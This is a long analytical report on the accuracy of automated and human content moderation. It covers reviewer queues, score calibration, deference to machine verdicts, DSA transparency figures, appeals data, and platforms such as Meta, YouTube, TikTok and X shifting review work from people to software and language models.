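Timing may be a bigger problem. The simulation ranks tweets by the engagement they received in ten minutes and then counts that same engagement as prevented, even though reviewers can't undo likes and reposts that have already happened. Early engagement is probably a reasonable guide to later engagement, but the system would prevent less of the total if reviewers reached tweets hours later. The ranking would also be less accurate in practice because it would depend on predicting which tweets were about to spread.

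Other assumptions raise the cost estimates, including the cautious choice of three reviewers per tweet. A classifier trained on the platform's own data could also rank tweets better than a public one. The English-language estimate ranges from 0.2% to 1.3% of revenue, depending on how many people read each tweet and how fast they work. A company like Twitter can afford costs of this size, though the exact percentages are less certain.

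### Queues in neglected languages

Fixed thresholds work only while reviewers can keep up. Suppose three people review posts in a language with few speakers and together handle 2,100 a day. If software sends them 2,500 a day, the backlog grows by 400 a day. After a month, 12,000 posts are waiting, and a new one takes nearly six days to reach a reviewer unless it has priority.

Lykouris and Weng propose a system that compares the expected harm of relying on the machine with the delay that another human review would cause, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. It therefore sends reviewers fewer posts when the queue is long and more when they have spare time. The system did better than simpler rules in simulations, and mathematical analysis also supports it, but the paper does not test it on a platform. The design also assumes that reviewers always judge correctly.

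Small languages often have worse classifiers as well as fewer reviewers. A worse classifier leaves more posts between the lower threshold, below which posts stay up, and the upper threshold, above which they are removed automatically, so these languages need more human review for the same number of posts. Platforms can shorten the queue by lowering the upper threshold, which causes more wrongful removals, or by raising the lower one, which misses more violations.

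The shortage can also persist because software learns only from the posts people review. If reviewers rarely see a kind of post, the platform gets few labels that could correct the classifier. Lykouris and Weng would reserve some reviewer time for posts whose labels are especially useful for training, even if the posts aren't urgent. A platform with one reviewer for a language may find reserving that time hard to justify.

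### Scores that overstate certainty

The escalation rule works poorly if the machine's confidence is inaccurate. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their confidence implied.

A common fix, called temperature scaling, converts each score to the total z from the earlier classifier formula, divides z by a number T and converts the result back to a score. The platform chooses T by testing the model on labelled posts. Hu found that the best T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. A T of 2.7 would lower a score of 0.99 to 0.85, and a T of 9.0 would lower it to 0.62. In the earlier example, lowering a mild insult's score from 0.99 to 0.62 would send it to a reviewer instead of straight to removal.

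This repair reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it can't change which posts have the lowest confidence scores, because it leaves their order the same. Hu also measured the errors that would remain if reviewers took the half of the posts with the lowest scores. On the other half, the error rate was 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and 24.7% for OLMo, and the repair would not lower either rate.

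These are fairly small, older models, but newer systems can have the same problem. Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev made high-confidence decisions in 48.7% of cases from six Reddit communities. Those decisions were 84.5% accurate, compared with 69.5% for all its decisions, so nearly one in six was still wrong. Laya's confidence often did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

The difference between test sets and ordinary traffic affects calibration as well as precision. Suppose a post scores 0.85 after calibration on a test like Hu's, in which half the items are harmful. If only 0.29% of a platform's posts are harmful, and the harmful and harmless posts otherwise resemble those in the test, the probability that this post is harmful is about 1.6%. A platform therefore needs to calibrate scores on a random sample of its own posts, and to repeat this when the mix of posts changes.

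Disagreement among reviewers makes calibration harder to measure. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) discusses the objection that the usual measure treats the majority label as the truth. If two of three reviewers consistently call a certain kind of post hateful, a classifier score of 0.67 matches the share who chose that label. But the majority label is "hateful" every time, so the score is too low by the usual measure.

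### Reviewers who defer to the machine

The escalation rule also assumes that reviewers form their own judgment. Someone who sees a high score next to a post may accept it without reading carefully, especially when tired or behind target. If a reviewer does this in a share d of cases, the expected saving from review falls to:

(1 − d) × (m − h) × L

In the death threat example, the machine is wrong 5% of the time and an independent reviewer 2%. If the reviewer copies the machine in 90% of cases and judges the rest independently, the combined error rate is 4.7%. The platform then pays the full price of a review for a tenth of the benefit of an independent one. The review may still be worth 25 cents when an error costs $1,000, but the platform would be wrong to assume that human review had made the decision safe.

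There is little direct evidence of how often moderators do this. *Power Echoes* (2026) notes that new biases have emerged when people and AI moderate together, and that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention. Lykouris and Weng mention compliance with machine advice as a general concern in fields where experts make the final decision, such as healthcare and bail. Neither gives a rate of deference for content moderation, so the 90% above is only an illustration.

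Deferring to the software would be especially harmful in a system like the Twitter simulation. Only about one in 22 of the top-ranked 3.2% of tweets was hateful, so a reviewer who assumed that every queued tweet was hateful would remove about 21 permitted tweets for every hateful one. Training the classifier on those decisions could then reinforce its mistakes, and the high agreement between reviewers and software would make both look accurate.

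A platform could measure how much the machine's verdict influences reviewers by hiding it on a random share of posts and comparing those reviewers' decisions with the decisions of reviewers who saw it. It could also mix in posts with known answers, including some that the machine had judged wrongly. Tonneau's team similarly mixed in hidden violations to check whether its annotators were paying attention.

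## The error rates platforms report

Large platforms test samples of their own decisions, and the DSA requires them to publish some of the results. They must file a record of each restriction in the EU's public database and report on their moderation at least once a year, or twice a year if they have 45 million or more monthly users in the EU.

These reports used to differ in format and categories. A common template has applied since the second half of 2025, and the first reports to use it were due in late February 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), outsiders can now easily compare platforms' moderation volumes and check each report against the database. Platforms must also report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation, both overall and for each of the EU's 24 official languages.

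### The figures for late 2025

Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures in the first three columns below from the platforms' reports. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
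| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63–86% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 95–98% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Over 100% (impossible) |

For each violation in a test, software on average misses (1 − recall) violations and wrongly flags recall × (1 − precision) / precision permitted posts. Those are all the errors it can make, so:

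share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

For TikTok, this gives 0.082 / (0.062 + 0.023), or about 96%, so about 9,640 of 10,000 test posts would have broken the rules. The software would have found 9,042 of these and wrongly flagged 222 of the 360 permitted posts. Flagging every post would have been 96% accurate, compared with 92% for TikTok's software.

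TikTok's ordinary traffic is nothing like this, since the company removes only about 0.5% of uploaded videos worldwide. TikTok probably tested its software on posts that the software or users had already flagged. If so, its recall of 0.94 leaves out every violation that neither had flagged. If the flagged posts contained only half of the violations on the platform, recall across the platform would be 0.47.

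Facebook's figures are consistent with a test in which at most about 1% of posts broke the rules, a share much closer to that in ordinary traffic. Its recall may be lower than TikTok's because Facebook also looked for violations that its software had never flagged. The two recall figures therefore don't show which company has better software.

YouTube's recall for user content is hard to reconcile with the extensive automated moderation it reports. In a million test posts, about 10,800 would have broken the rules, and the software would have found 16 of them. YouTube may have sampled only content that was still online after the software had removed everything it could. Even software that caught nearly all violations would score close to zero on such a sample. YouTube may also have counted only the violations that software removed without human involvement.

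Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all describe the same set of posts. Even if every post in the test had been a violation, the precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 0.89, not 0.84. Snapchat may have averaged results from different countries or used separate samples. Other platforms may have done the same, so the implied shares for them are rough estimates.

Precision can also be high because the test sample contains an unusually large share of rule-breaking posts. X's figures imply that its software wrongly flagged about 0.6% of permitted posts. If only 0.29% of posts broke the rules, as in the earlier example of hate speech on Twitter, the same software would have a precision of about 33% rather than 99.8%.

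The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered seven and Pinterest none. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content. A single figure for a country such as Belgium can hide poor performance in Dutch, French or German.

### Where the database and the reports disagree

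The database and the periodic reports should describe the same decisions. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two sources' counts of how often each platform acted on its own initiative in the second half of 2025 against content or accounts that broke its rules.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
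| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions as it filed in the database. Snapchat, by contrast, filed about 1.76 million database records for notices of illegal content but reported only 2,961 actions.

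X filed database records only for illegal content that someone had reported. It labelled almost all of these posts as synthetic media and marked nearly all the decisions as manual. Yet X's *TERREG Report 2025*, on terrorist content, describes a hybrid system of machine learning, hand-written rules and large language models. Trujillo and colleagues rated X's database records the worst of the eight platforms and its periodic report among the best. They suspect that separate teams produce the records and the report.

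Facebook and Instagram marked none of their database records as fully automated. But Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) attributes 19.3 million of 23.8 million EU content removals in the first half of that year, or 81%, to automation. The automated share was 99% for spam, 94% for adult nudity, 49% for hateful conduct and 11% for violence and incitement. Without spam, the overall share would be 66%.

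TikTok's shares are more consistent. It marked 91% of its database records for late 2025 as fully automated, and Social Media Today reports that 94.1% of its removals in the first half of 2026 involved no human review. The gap between TikTok's 91% and Meta's zero probably comes more from how the companies define "fully automated" than from how they moderate.

Even one company's figures can be hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2025. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026), the total rose to 112 million in the second half, when it included comments for the first time. It was about 104 million in the first half of 2026. If software handles a larger share of comments than of videos, adding comments would also raise the automated share, even if TikTok moderated videos the same way.

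Some other numbers are wrong or late. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. X submitted half of its database records more than a month after the decision. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) is a second version, released about a month after the first. Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions of automation and automatic checks on every report before publication. Those checks would catch wrong language codes and impossible combinations such as Snapchat's, but they wouldn't show whether a platform had tested its software on a fair sample.

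### Meta's "less than 0.1%"

In December 2025 Meta announced that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced "hundreds of billions of pieces of content" in that quarter. If the total was 200 billion, Meta could have wrongly removed almost 200 million pieces in three months.

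Meta's own estimate of its mistakes was lower. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports it as at least 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, a total of 52.7 million, or about 570,000 a day.

The 0.1% figure is a weak test because Meta removes so little of what people post. In the same announcement, Meta reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Combined with the counts of mistakes, these figures imply at least 490 million removals. If Meta removed 490 million out of 200 billion items, the 0.1% statement would have been true even if two in every five removals were wrong.

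Other platforms could make the same kind of claim. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million of them, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reinstated videos were 4.8% of removals but about 0.02% of uploads.

Meta's precision figure is much more informative and covers decisions by both software and reviewers. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff label samples of removed content, sometimes with two people per item and a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one removal in 11 or 12 was a mistake by Meta's own standard.

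An overall precision of 91% can hide much worse results for a particular policy. If Facebook removed 300 million items as spam with 92% precision and 8 million as threats with 55% precision, overall precision would be 91%, although nearly half of the removals for threats would be wrong. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) recognises this problem and explains that Meta measures precision for each policy before adding up the mistakes. Publishing those separate figures would be more useful than publishing the total.

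The result also depends on the people who label the samples. Meta reported a rise in the prevalence of nudity and graphic violence in the third quarter of 2025, but attributed it largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows. A similar change could raise or lower measured precision even if Meta removed the same content. The precision figure can also miss short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a "very brief period" in late 2025.

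None of these figures counts missed violations.

### Appeals inside the platform

Appeals are a check that doesn't depend on which sample the platform chooses. Facebook users in the EU filed about 2.25 million complaints against content removals in the first half of 2025, and Meta restored 786,000 items. The shares below are approximate because some appeals concerned earlier removals.

| Reason for removal | Removals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Removals restored |
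|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Violence and incitement | 18% | 16% | 2.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Spam | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| All removals | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Facebook restored the same share of removals for cybersecurity as for hateful conduct. Its cybersecurity decisions look eight times worse when judged by the share of appeals that succeeded, because users whose posts it removed as hateful were far more likely to appeal, and most of them lost.

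Even the share of removals that are later reversed can leave out most mistakes. If Facebook's global precision of about 90% applied in the EU, roughly 2.4 million of the 23.8 million removals would have been wrong, three times as many as Meta restored. Meta cautions that some restored posts had not been removed in error and that some wrongly removed posts are never restored.

Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated removals that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, but for Facebook content in individual EU languages it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Because the combined rate is lower than the rate for any single language, it must include a lot of material that the language figures leave out, such as Instagram posts or content with no identifiable language.

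The differences between languages are also hard to interpret. Meta's overturn rate was 18.5% in German and 9.7% in Polish. Its software might be less accurate in German, but German speakers might also appeal more often, or Meta's larger German-language team might be better at correcting mistakes. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean few mistakes, since a platform that rejected every appeal would have an overturn rate of zero.

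Experts commissioned by Facebook made a similar point in 2019, according to the DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. They wanted the company to publish reversal rates along with precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. On their own, counts of reversals are even less informative than reversal rates. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that platforms overturned nearly 50 million decisions under the Act, which could reflect frequent mistakes, a good appeals system or an enormous number of decisions.

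### Appeals to an outside body

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the out-of-court settlement body's decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. Its staff judge whether a platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. They had access to the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59%.

| Platform | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
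|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 55% | 55% |
| Instagram | 47% | 71% |
| TikTok | 49% | 63% |
| YouTube | – | 53% |

Appeals Centre Europe overturned 70% of decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech, but only 31% for content reported as misinformation. Among decisions to remove content, the overturn rate was highest for restricted goods and services, at 65%.

These rates are far higher than the platforms' own figures. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed content after about 10% of complaints from people whose reports it had rejected. Appeals Centre Europe sided with the complainant in 55% of such cases. This suggests that a rejected complaint is weak evidence that the original decision was right, though it doesn't prove that Facebook's internal review is unfair, because the two sets of cases differ.

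The overturn rate for removals can be 52% even if most removals are correct, because users with a good case may be more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them by mistake. If 10% of the users with a good case appeal, but only 0.5% of the others do, a perfect appeals body will receive 500 good appeals and 475 bad ones. It will overturn 51% of the decisions it reviews, although the platform's precision is 95%.

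Campaign groups make the sample even less typical. Three organisations that monitor hate speech in Slovakia, Poland and the Balkan diaspora supplied nearly half of the reviewed cases about content left online, and Appeals Centre Europe sided with them in 68% of those cases. Another group submitted hundreds of racist comments about one football match for review, and has won all 20 cases decided so far. These groups have exposed real failures, but they were looking for violations, so their success rate doesn't measure how often platforms miss violations.

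Platforms also influence the sample by choosing which content to hand over. Appeals Centre Europe issued another 7,378 decisions in the user's favour by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Including these would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%, but nobody had checked whether the platform was wrong in those cases. The problem is worst for account suspensions, where platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. Appeals Centre Europe overturned only 35% of the suspensions it could review.

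For content removals, it issued nearly 1,800 decisions but could review only about 590, of which it overturned 306. The platforms' error rate across all these decisions could be anywhere from 17%, if they were right in every case it could not review, to 84%, if they were wrong in all of them. The missing content makes it impossible to give a useful error rate even for the removals that users disputed.

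### What a sound audit would sample

An auditor who wants to measure both precision and recall should sample posts at random as users upload them, before software or reviewers act. The platform would keep a copy of each sampled post and moderate the original as usual. Independent reviewers would then judge the copies without knowing what the platform had decided. The sample would include violations that nobody flagged and posts that software removed immediately, which avoids both problems that the platforms' figures suggest.

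Such a sample would contain few removals, so the auditor should also draw a random sample of removed posts. If precision is about 90%, around 860 removals are enough to measure it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. At the earlier rate of 60 to 80 cents per post for three reviews, the sample would cost $520 to $690 to review. An auditor could afford to repeat the measurement for each major policy and language, and to measure human and automated decisions separately.

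Recall is much more expensive to measure because violations are rare. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, the auditor needs about 34,500 random posts to find 100 hateful ones, enough to measure recall to within about ten percentage points. Reviewing each post three times would cost $21,000 to $28,000. Sampling more heavily from posts with high classifier scores would reduce the cost, but the auditor would have to correct for the oversampling when calculating recall and still check plenty of low-scoring posts. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, many of the hateful tweets had low scores.

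The auditor should also weight the results by views. Reviewers need to see the surrounding conversation and the version of the policy that applied at the time. Publishing how often reviewers disagreed with each other would show how many apparent errors were open to dispute.

The recall sample would cost about $500,000 to $660,000 at US wages for all 24 official EU languages. For languages such as Maltese, finding reviewers would be harder than paying them.

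## What happened when platforms moved work from people to machines

Evidence on what happened when platforms replaced reviewers with software comes from the pandemic, company announcements, staff who spoke to reporters and users who lost their accounts. In nearly every episode, something else changed at the same time, which makes the effect of the switch hard to isolate. An audit of the same platform before and after the switch would show that effect fairly directly.

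### YouTube in the spring of 2020

YouTube's software normally sends suspicious videos to human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. When covid-19 kept most reviewers at home, YouTube could either limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could check, and miss more violations, or let software remove videos without human review, and wrongly remove more permitted ones, according to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). It chose the second option, knowingly accepting lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

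| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Removals appealed | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,500 | 161,000 |
| Removals reversed | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The counts are YouTube's own, as reported in the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown*, TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and TYI (2020). The removal percentages are calculated from these counts.

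Appeals could also have succeeded more often because uploaders filed fewer weak ones, but uploaders appealed almost the same share of removals in both quarters, so the precision of removals probably fell. If YouTube reversed the same share of its usual 6 million removals as before, it reversed about 2.2% of the extra 5.4 million, roughly three times the old rate.

YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals, and they may have caught mistakes that a busier team would have missed. It stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that count towards losing a channel, for most videos removed by software alone. This gave uploaders less reason to appeal, so the rise in mistakes may have been larger than the table shows.

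YouTube's total was about 25% higher than in the same quarter of 2019, when it removed just under 9 million videos, and nearly double the winter total. Removals for violent extremism rose most sharply, from about 260,000 to 921,000 in one quarter. YouTube didn't publish an estimate of how many of these removals were correct, so it is impossible to weigh the extra violations it caught against the permitted videos it removed.

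### Facebook's mixed results

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020 and brought many back online over the following months. The table shows how many pieces of content it acted on, with figures from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, and from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020).

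| Content acted on | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8 million | 3.2 million | 6.5 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 0.5 million | 1.0 million |
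| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 0.3 million | 1.3 million |

The third column helps separate the effect of losing reviewers from other effects. Actions against self-harm content on Instagram fell by nearly 80% and then fully recovered, which suggests that this work depended on people. Actions against hate speech rose and stayed high after many reviewers had returned, so better software is a more likely cause than the reviewers' absence. Facebook had expanded its hate speech detection in English, Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese during the first half of the year.

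Platforms can use software to find identical and near-identical copies of known self-harm and child exploitation images. Rosen explains that human reviewers also help to improve this software. With fewer people confirming new material, the software presumably had fewer originals to match against.

Facebook still had less review capacity than normal during the third-quarter recovery, and reserved it for the most sensitive material, including self-harm. On Facebook itself, actions against self-harm content had begun to fall before the pandemic. They dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work until March, and then to 911,000 in the second quarter.

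These figures count only the content Facebook acted on, not what it missed. Prevalence, the share of views that were of violating content, would have been a better guide, but Facebook couldn't calculate it for nudity or graphic violence that spring. Its first global prevalence figure for hate speech, 0.10% to 0.11% of views, covered the third quarter, so there was no earlier figure to compare it with.

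An outside test could have filled the gap. In January 2020 Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague published an experiment in which they reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules, and Facebook took down about half. Repeating the test that summer would have given a rough measure of how much the company's response to reports had changed.

Facebook's figures are even weaker evidence of wrongful removals, because it almost stopped hearing appeals. Users could object to a decision, but the company warned them that it probably wouldn't review it. Without any appeal, it restored 533,000 posts removed as terrorist content and 135,000 removed as organised hate, about 6% and 3% of its actions in those categories respectively. EFF argues that the changes in restorations suggest that many more wrongly removed posts stayed down. YouTube recorded more mistakes in the same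 months, partly because it kept checking for them.

In March 2020, as an emergency measure, Facebook warned that some user reports would get no human review. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that the company was still sending that message three years later for reports its software rated as lower risk.

### Meta turns its filters down in 2025

Meta did the opposite in January 2025 and cut back automated enforcement against lesser violations to reduce mistakes. It kept using software to find illegal material and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. Later that year, Meta reported that it had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to The Post Millennial.

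A platform can make fewer mistakes without making more accurate decisions. Suppose it makes a million removals a week with 80% precision, so 200,000 of them are wrong. If it cuts removals by three-quarters at the same precision, it makes 50,000 mistakes, or 75% fewer, but it also stops removing 600,000 real violations. Meta had relaxed some of its rules at the same time, including those on immigration and gender, so some posts that it used to remove correctly no longer counted as violations.

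The best evidence that this didn't lead to many more missed violations at Meta is that the company reported steady prevalence of violating content in most categories. Prevalence rose for nudity and graphic violence, which Meta attributed largely to reviewer training, and there was a similar rise in bullying on Facebook. The training explanation could well be true, but it means that Meta's way of measuring prevalence changed over the same period. Having the retrained reviewers relabel some older samples would have separated the effect of training from any real change in prevalence.

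### Language models replace reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. These systems use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta reported several results from early tests:

- The software caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower.
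- It stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
- User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- Views of ads containing scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

Software is likely to do well on scams and stolen accounts because it can recognise a combination of steps that each look harmless to a reviewer. In one of Meta's examples, someone logged in from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile.

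The solicitation result is harder to interpret because Meta didn't say what share of the solicitation on the platform its review teams were finding. The software found twice as much as they did, which could mean 20% instead of 10%, or 90% instead of 45%. The 7% fall in views of bad ads is less impressive, but it measures what users saw.

Meta promised to deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed current methods. The Financial Times reported that language models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% for some categories by the end of 2026 (cited in Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). The change would reportedly save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason (The Decoder, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too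 fast*).

Meta cut staff as it moved moderation work to AI. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) describes contractors losing work as Meta let their contracts expire. In May Meta had announced 8,000 job cuts across the company, including some on its integrity teams, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026). Any later change in enforcement could therefore come from the models, the loss of the people who used to correct them, or both.

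### "13% fewer mistakes"

In November 2026, Meta claimed that its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. On the same day, the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees describing the change as a mess. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises both the claim and the accounts.

Even if these figures are accurate, the improvement is modest. Suppose reviewers remove 100 posts, 90 of them correctly. Models that found 10% more violations and made 13% fewer mistakes would remove 99 posts correctly and about nine wrongly, raising precision from 90% to 92%. Meta would still gain a lot financially, because language models cost so much less per post than US reviewers that they would be worth using even if they only matched the reviewers' performance.

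Low prices also encourage a platform to check more posts. If the 13% refers to mistakes per decision, total mistakes rise once the models make over 15% more decisions than the reviewers did.

The figures may also be out of date. Meta gave the same 13% and 10% to the Financial Times in June, and in November said they came from its "latest tests". In between, it was moving its moderation from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. It seems more likely that Meta was repeating an earlier result than that the new model matched the old one to the percentage point. Meta's statement also left out the size of the test, the mix of languages and how Meta decided what counted as a mistake.

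The employees said the systems handled nuance badly, especially in languages other than English, and often took down posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size. One employee tried to contact colleagues about a problem and found whole teams no longer existed.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes, 80 on posts in a few major languages and 20 on posts in all the others. If the models make 25% fewer mistakes in the major languages and 35% more in the others, they make 60 and 27. The total falls by 13%, to 87, but speakers of the smaller languages are worse off.

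Employees can reliably describe which teams were disbanded and how hard it has become to get a mistake fixed. They are much less able to judge how often the models err, because they mostly see the cases that went wrong. They may also be worried about their jobs, which could bias them against the models. Meta has the opposite bias, and only Meta has the data to establish how often the models err.

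A 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, gives some outside support to the complaint about languages. The report, cited by EFF, found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired too few annotators who speak them. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. But a system can still perform poorly in a language it covers, and a test scored against inaccurate labels might not reveal this.

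Meta's published precision was at least as high in the middle of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025, so it gives no sign of a general collapse. However, these figures cover all removals, including the many made by older software alone, and they stop before the complaints of autumn 2026. A much better test would be to apply the random-sample audit described earlier to both reviewers and models, using the same posts. Meta could publish the results by language at little cost.

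### Staff cuts at TikTok and X

The number of TikTok moderators for the EU fell by 41% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. By then, software handled nearly all of TikTok's removals alone. Software seems to have replaced some of these moderators, but TikTok also moved some of the work elsewhere.

The effect on accuracy is unknown. Removal totals can't be compared over time because TikTok started including comments partway through. Its precision and recall figures for late 2025 have no equivalents from before the cuts. Those figures also wouldn't show whether its software had started missing more hate speech that nobody reported, because TikTok seems to have tested an unusual sample.

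After Elon Musk took over X in 2022, he dismantled much of its trust and safety operation without announcing a replacement. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that use of derogatory terms for gay men then rose by 58% and for transgender people by 62%, according to APC. Musk also restored banned accounts, sold verification and attacked moderation as censorship, any of which could have encouraged abuse. Counts of slurs include quotations and reclaimed uses as well. Tonneau and colleagues blame the previous management for most of the hateful tweets they found still online. If they are right, the old staff hadn't been very effective against hate speech either.

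### Wrongful account bans

People can lose a business or years of photographs when they are banned by mistake, and Meta's users have reported waves of such bans since mid-2025. In June 2025, a malfunction suspended Facebook groups and accounts around the world, according to OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group and Account Bans Worldwide* (2025). By August, users were complaining that Meta had falsely accused them of child sexual exploitation. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025) puts the number of wrongful suspensions in the thousands. Meta admitted some errors but denied a widespread problem.

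A petition against the bans had more than 36,000 signatures when Slashdot summarised the BBC's reporting that August, and more than 60,000 by July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026). Signatures are a poor basis for estimating an error rate, since people can sign without having lost an account. A highly precise system can also wrongly ban many people. If a platform banned a million accounts for child exploitation and was right 99% of the time, it would falsely accuse 10,000 people.

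The first waves came well before Meta's March 2026 announcement, so they can't be a result of it. Meta also said its older tools had banned all five accounts that the New York Times asked about in 2026. If so, these cases are evidence against the older tools, and the newer models might have avoided some of these cases.

Replacing the tool that bans people wouldn't fix the appeals process, in which users can't tell from a rejection whether anyone read their case. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, appealed when Meta accused her of fraud. A week later she got a refusal that ruled out further review. The Next Web describes her appeal as automated, although Meta had said people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts.

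Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. A human reviewer who looked only at the posts might have made the same mistake, because the decision depended on who had posted them. Rodney sent identity documents and contacted Meta staff on LinkedIn, without success until the Times intervened. Automated support can also create new security weaknesses. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

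The Oversight Board took its first case on a permanent account ban in 2026 and received more than 750 eligible public comments. Many came from people who said that Meta had banned them and rejected their appeals without any human involvement. Because the commenters chose to write in, their comments don't show how common this is. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the ban but criticised Meta for missing the violations for too long. The account had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta reviewed them only after she complained to employees she knew.

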